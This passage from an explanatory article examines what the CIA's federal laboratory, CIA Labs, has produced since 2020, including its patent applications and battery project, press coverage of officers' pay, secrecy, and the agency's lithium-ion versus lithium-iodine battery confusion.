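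In-Q-Tel's role has meanwhile grown. In October 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced an agreement with the CIA and In-Q-Tel (Newsroom America, *Pentagon's Critical Technologies Office Partners With In-Q-Tel to Speed Tech to Warfighters*, 2026). In-Q-Tel will look for companies in six fields, including applied artificial intelligence, quantum technology and biomanufacturing, and check that their technology works. The department will find military users for the technology and aims to have prototypes in field trials within 12 months. The announcement did not specify a task for the CIA or mention CIA Labs.

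## What the lab has produced and how outsiders judged it

By March 2022, CIA officials had described three patent applications, a pilot programme on energy and a battery project. No later results are publicly known.

### Patents and projects, 2020 to 2022

The first patent applications predate the lab's launch. Meyerriecks told the September 2020 summit, a week before the launch, that the agency already had two provisional patents, but she gave no details, according to C4ISRNET. De Haay then confirmed to Nextgov that the lab's team had filed them. The inventions almost certainly came from research the CIA was already doing.

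A "provisional patent" is really a provisional application. It describes the invention and secures a filing date, but examiners never assess it. It lapses after 12 months unless the applicant files a full application.

By November 2020 there were three patent applications, one related to battery life, according to Washingtonian. In December Code and Dagger reported that Meyerriecks said the lab's workers had three "conditional patents". American law has no conditional patents, so she or the outlet probably meant provisional applications. If so, the lab had no patents at the end of 2020 and had a year from filing to pursue or drop each of the three inventions.

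In March 2022 Lewis told The Washington Times that the lab had "a few patents in the pipeline". The first two provisional applications had lapsed by then, so those inventions were still pending only if the CIA had filed full applications for them. Lewis may have meant those inventions, newer ones or both.

He also said the lab was going ahead with a pilot programme on energy technologies. A battery project had grown out of a paper published around 2015, which other researchers had largely ignored. This is probably the stalled university research he had described to Federal News Network. The newspaper did not identify the paper, or say whether the project belonged to the energy pilot or was connected to the 2020 battery application.

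The battery project is the best evidence that the lab did what its founders wanted, which was to find promising outside research and help develop it. But Lewis did not say that the project had produced a working battery. He also did not disclose the lab's partners or staff numbers, so outsiders cannot judge how much to expect from the lab.

### The search for later results

A granted patent is the easiest result to check, because the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office publishes every one. Web searches turn up no patent granted to the CIA since 2020. A search of the Patent Office's database would be stronger evidence, though the listed owner doesn't always identify the agency. The office's *U.S. Government Patents*, which counts patents from 1969 to 2008 by their first-named owner, lists one for the CIA and 191 for the NSA. It lists another 91 under "United States of America", and some of those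 could have come from any agency.

The CIA owned at least one public patent before 2020, which also weakens MIT Technology Review's claim that officers could file publicly for the first time that year. However, a single patent in 40 years was clearly an exception.

Applications are harder to trace than patents. The Patent Office normally publishes a full application 18 months after the earliest filing date, but an applicant that does not plan to file abroad can ask it not to. Provisional applications that lapse and applications under a secrecy order also stay unpublished. The CIA could therefore have dropped all three of its 2020 inventions, or kept them secret, without leaving a public record.

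Research that the CIA pays a company to do is even harder to identify. The newsletter FedInvent complains in *FedInvent DOD 2025 Analysis* that some contractors' patents credit only a "classified agency". An earlier issue, *The 2024 FedInvent Rundown*, counted 6,881 taxpayer-funded patents granted in 2024, of which 767 had a federal employee among the inventors. It covers agencies with as few as one or two patents, such as the Treasury and the Smithsonian, but does not mention the CIA. The omission is weak evidence, because the newsletter was saving the intelligence agencies for a later issue.

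The Federal Laboratory Consortium's *FLC 2025 National Meeting Awards Publication* (2025) and *FLC 2026 National Meeting Awards Publication* (2026) also don't list the CIA among the winners. Laboratories have to apply for these awards, and the consortium had only 83 applicants in 2026, so most of its more than 300 members probably win nothing in a typical year.

The NSA did win in 2025, for an encryption device that lets trusted machines exchange data over an untrusted network. The head of the company Forward Edge-AI chose the patent from the NSA's portfolio and joined the research. Students at Bowie State University worked on the device in spring 2022 under a CRADA. Forward Edge-AI now sells a product based on it. The Federal Laboratory Consortium names the company, two other licensees and eight NSA employees.

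The CIA offers companies no comparable way to find its inventions. The Federal Laboratory Consortium's entry for the agency lists no inventions and links only to the CIA's home page. As of August 2026, the lab's own page lists no patents, licences or partners. The requirement that every patent name its inventors may be another obstacle, since some CIA officers work under cover.

Neither the CIA nor any company has announced a licence for one of the lab's inventions, and there is no public record of a royalty payment to an officer. A laboratory can do a lot of joint research before it earns anything. The Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, a 2026 winner, developed an ingredient that strengthens vaccines. Over nine years, the ingredient led to 46 CRADAs but only one commercial licence agreement, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium. That licence, held by Pfizer, has brought in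 enough money for the institute to fund research and reward inventors.

Federal agencies that run laboratories must report on their technology transfer every year. The Department of Commerce (2024) published such a report for fiscal year 2023, but no CIA equivalent has surfaced. Agencies submit these reports with their budget requests, and the CIA's request is classified, so the CIA may well write a report that the public cannot see. That report could include figures for its patents and licence income. *Federal technology transfer successes continue to increase, NIST report finds* (Federal Laboratory Consortium, 2021) describes a government-wide summary that covered 11 agencies, but only up to fiscal year 2017, before the lab opened.

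The CIA wanted the lab to attract recruits and partners, so it had good reason to publicise any success. In an article for its 75th anniversary, the CIA (2022) listed inventions that had reached the public, including software for analysing satellite images that it shared with breast cancer researchers in 1994. The article mentions the "newly created CIA Labs", but every invention it lists is older than the lab. A major commercial success since 2020 is therefore unlikely, though small licences, or results that the CIA uses in secret, are entirely possible.

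### The focus on pay

The first press reports were mostly about money. The Hustle's *The CIA has a plan to poach Big Tech employees* used the hypothetical example of an officer who invents "an 8G network" during a shift and keeps 15% of the income. The Hill's *CIA creates its own federal lab* gave the officers' share and its cap near the top.

Much of this coverage came from one MIT Technology Review article, which Axios, Nextgov, The Hill and The Hustle all cited. The CIA's launch notice mentioned patents and licences but not what officers could earn. The article supplied those figures after the magazine spoke to Meyerriecks. The Hustle misreported the article's salary comparison as a claim that $150,000 was about twice the average CIA salary.

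*CIA Announces Launch of New Federal Laboratory*, a notice from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, gave engineers a different account, opening with the lab's research aims and its interest in working with universities and other laboratories. That emphasis is closer to Lewis's later explanation, in which isolation from outside research mattered more than pay. But Meyerriecks and the agency's recruiters did promote the financial motive that the press reported.

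### How much would become public

The Federal Laboratory Consortium's welcome to the lab included a doubt about openness that came from a journalist, Billy Mitchell. The consortium had reprinted his FedScoop article, *CIA launches federal lab to support innovative intelligence breakthroughs*, in which he pointed to the agency's long history of secret inventions.

Meyerriecks thought the agency was holding back too much. According to C4ISRNET, she told the September summit that anyone content to finish a technology and then wait "for the next procurement opportunity" was "part of the problem". She told Washingtonian that there was "nothing spooky" about working with industry and that the CIA had a lot of untapped intellectual property.

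The CIA was more cautious about promising taxpayers a return, which it offered only "to the extent possible". The agency decides what is possible, and it has published so little since then that Mitchell's doubt looks justified.

### Batteries and armed drones

In MIT Technology Review, O'Neill asked how the CIA would use the lab's inventions and contrasted two of the agency's earlier technologies. Meyerriecks had told him that the CIA helped to develop lithium-ion batteries during the Cold War, and O'Neill called that technology uncontroversial. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the agency put resources into drones, which he said had made covert assassination "a weapon of choice for every American president since 9/11", despite doubts about its legality.

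The battery example appears to be wrong. According to the CIA's museum page, the agency developed the lithium-iodine battery in the 1960s for surveillance equipment and reconnaissance satellites, and shared the research with doctors in the 1970s. A lithium-iodine battery cannot be recharged, but it supplies a small current for years, which suits a heart pacemaker. The lithium-ion batteries in phones are rechargeable and work differently. John Goodenough, Stanley Whittingham and Akira Yoshino shared the 2019 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing them, beginning in the 1970s.

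The CIA has confused the lithium-ion battery with the lithium-iodine battery for years. A CIA article from 2012 credited the DS&T with the lithium-ion battery. The museum page describes the lithium-iodine battery correctly but then says that phones and digital cameras benefit from the same technology. In July 2026 the CIA's general page on technology still said that the lithium-ion battery "began at CIA", directly above a link to the story of the lithium-iodine battery. Nextgov made the same mistake in 2020, when it wrote that the agency had created the concept for the lithium-ion battery in the 1960s, the correct decade for the lithium-iodine battery.

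The pacemaker story has some outside support. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University that collects declassified documents, credits the CIA's Office of Technical Service with "a key component of heart pacemaker technology". O'Neill's contrast therefore still holds for the correct battery. The example also shows that the CIA could pass an invention to the public half a century before it had a federal laboratory.

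Meyerriecks argued that licensing makes technology available "in a way that allows the level of the water to rise for all". A company could license a better battery from the CIA for medical implants or cars, but the agency could still put the same battery in an armed drone, so the argument does not answer O'Neill's question. The inventions that raise the hardest questions about their use are also the ones the CIA is most likely to keep secret. O'Neill did not report any response from Meyerriecks about drones.

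### Duplication and bureaucracy

The Washington Times predicted that people would ask whether the CIA was duplicating the work of hundreds of other federal laboratories and adding a layer of bureaucracy. Batteries are an obvious example of such overlap. In-Q-Tel had backed Imprint Energy, a maker of ultrathin zinc batteries for small devices such as drones and radios, according to Nextgov's *Developer of experimental batteries raises In-Q-Tel funding* (2012). The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) was also working on power for intelligence officers' equipment, and its *RESILIENCE* (2021) describes the need for batteries that still work after long storage and in extreme conditions.

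These projects may complement each other. Lewis said too little about the CIA's battery to show whether it overlaps with either of them, but he expected membership of the Federal Laboratory Consortium to help the agency avoid repeating other laboratories' work.

Arthur Herman, a historian of wartime industry at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the newspaper that duplication could be "not a bad thing". He thought the Joint Strike Fighter, for example, might have cost less and arrived sooner if Lockheed Martin had faced a rival developing an equivalent aircraft. The comparison only partly fits, because two government laboratories with separate budgets may not have the same reason to cut costs as companies competing for one customer.

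A better argument for overlap is that a second group may notice what the first one missed. The newspaper gave the battery project as an example, since it began with a paper that hardly anyone had followed up. Herman's quoted remarks did not address the worry about bureaucracy. The lab's small staff and lack of buildings limit the added bureaucracy, although officers still have another office to work with.

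Herman said government can play a key part in innovation but finds it "really tough" to play an important role in manufacturing, and should let companies work out how to make things. This is more an argument for CIA Labs' plan to pass technologies on to industry than a criticism of the lab, but it means the lab's success depends partly on manufacturers it does not control.

Herman is the only outside expert these news reports quote on the lab. General web searches turn up no comment from members of Congress, former CIA officers, academics or civil liberties groups, though some may have discussed it in hearings or specialist publications. Outsiders have had little to judge, since the CIA has published no budget for the lab and announced no product from it.
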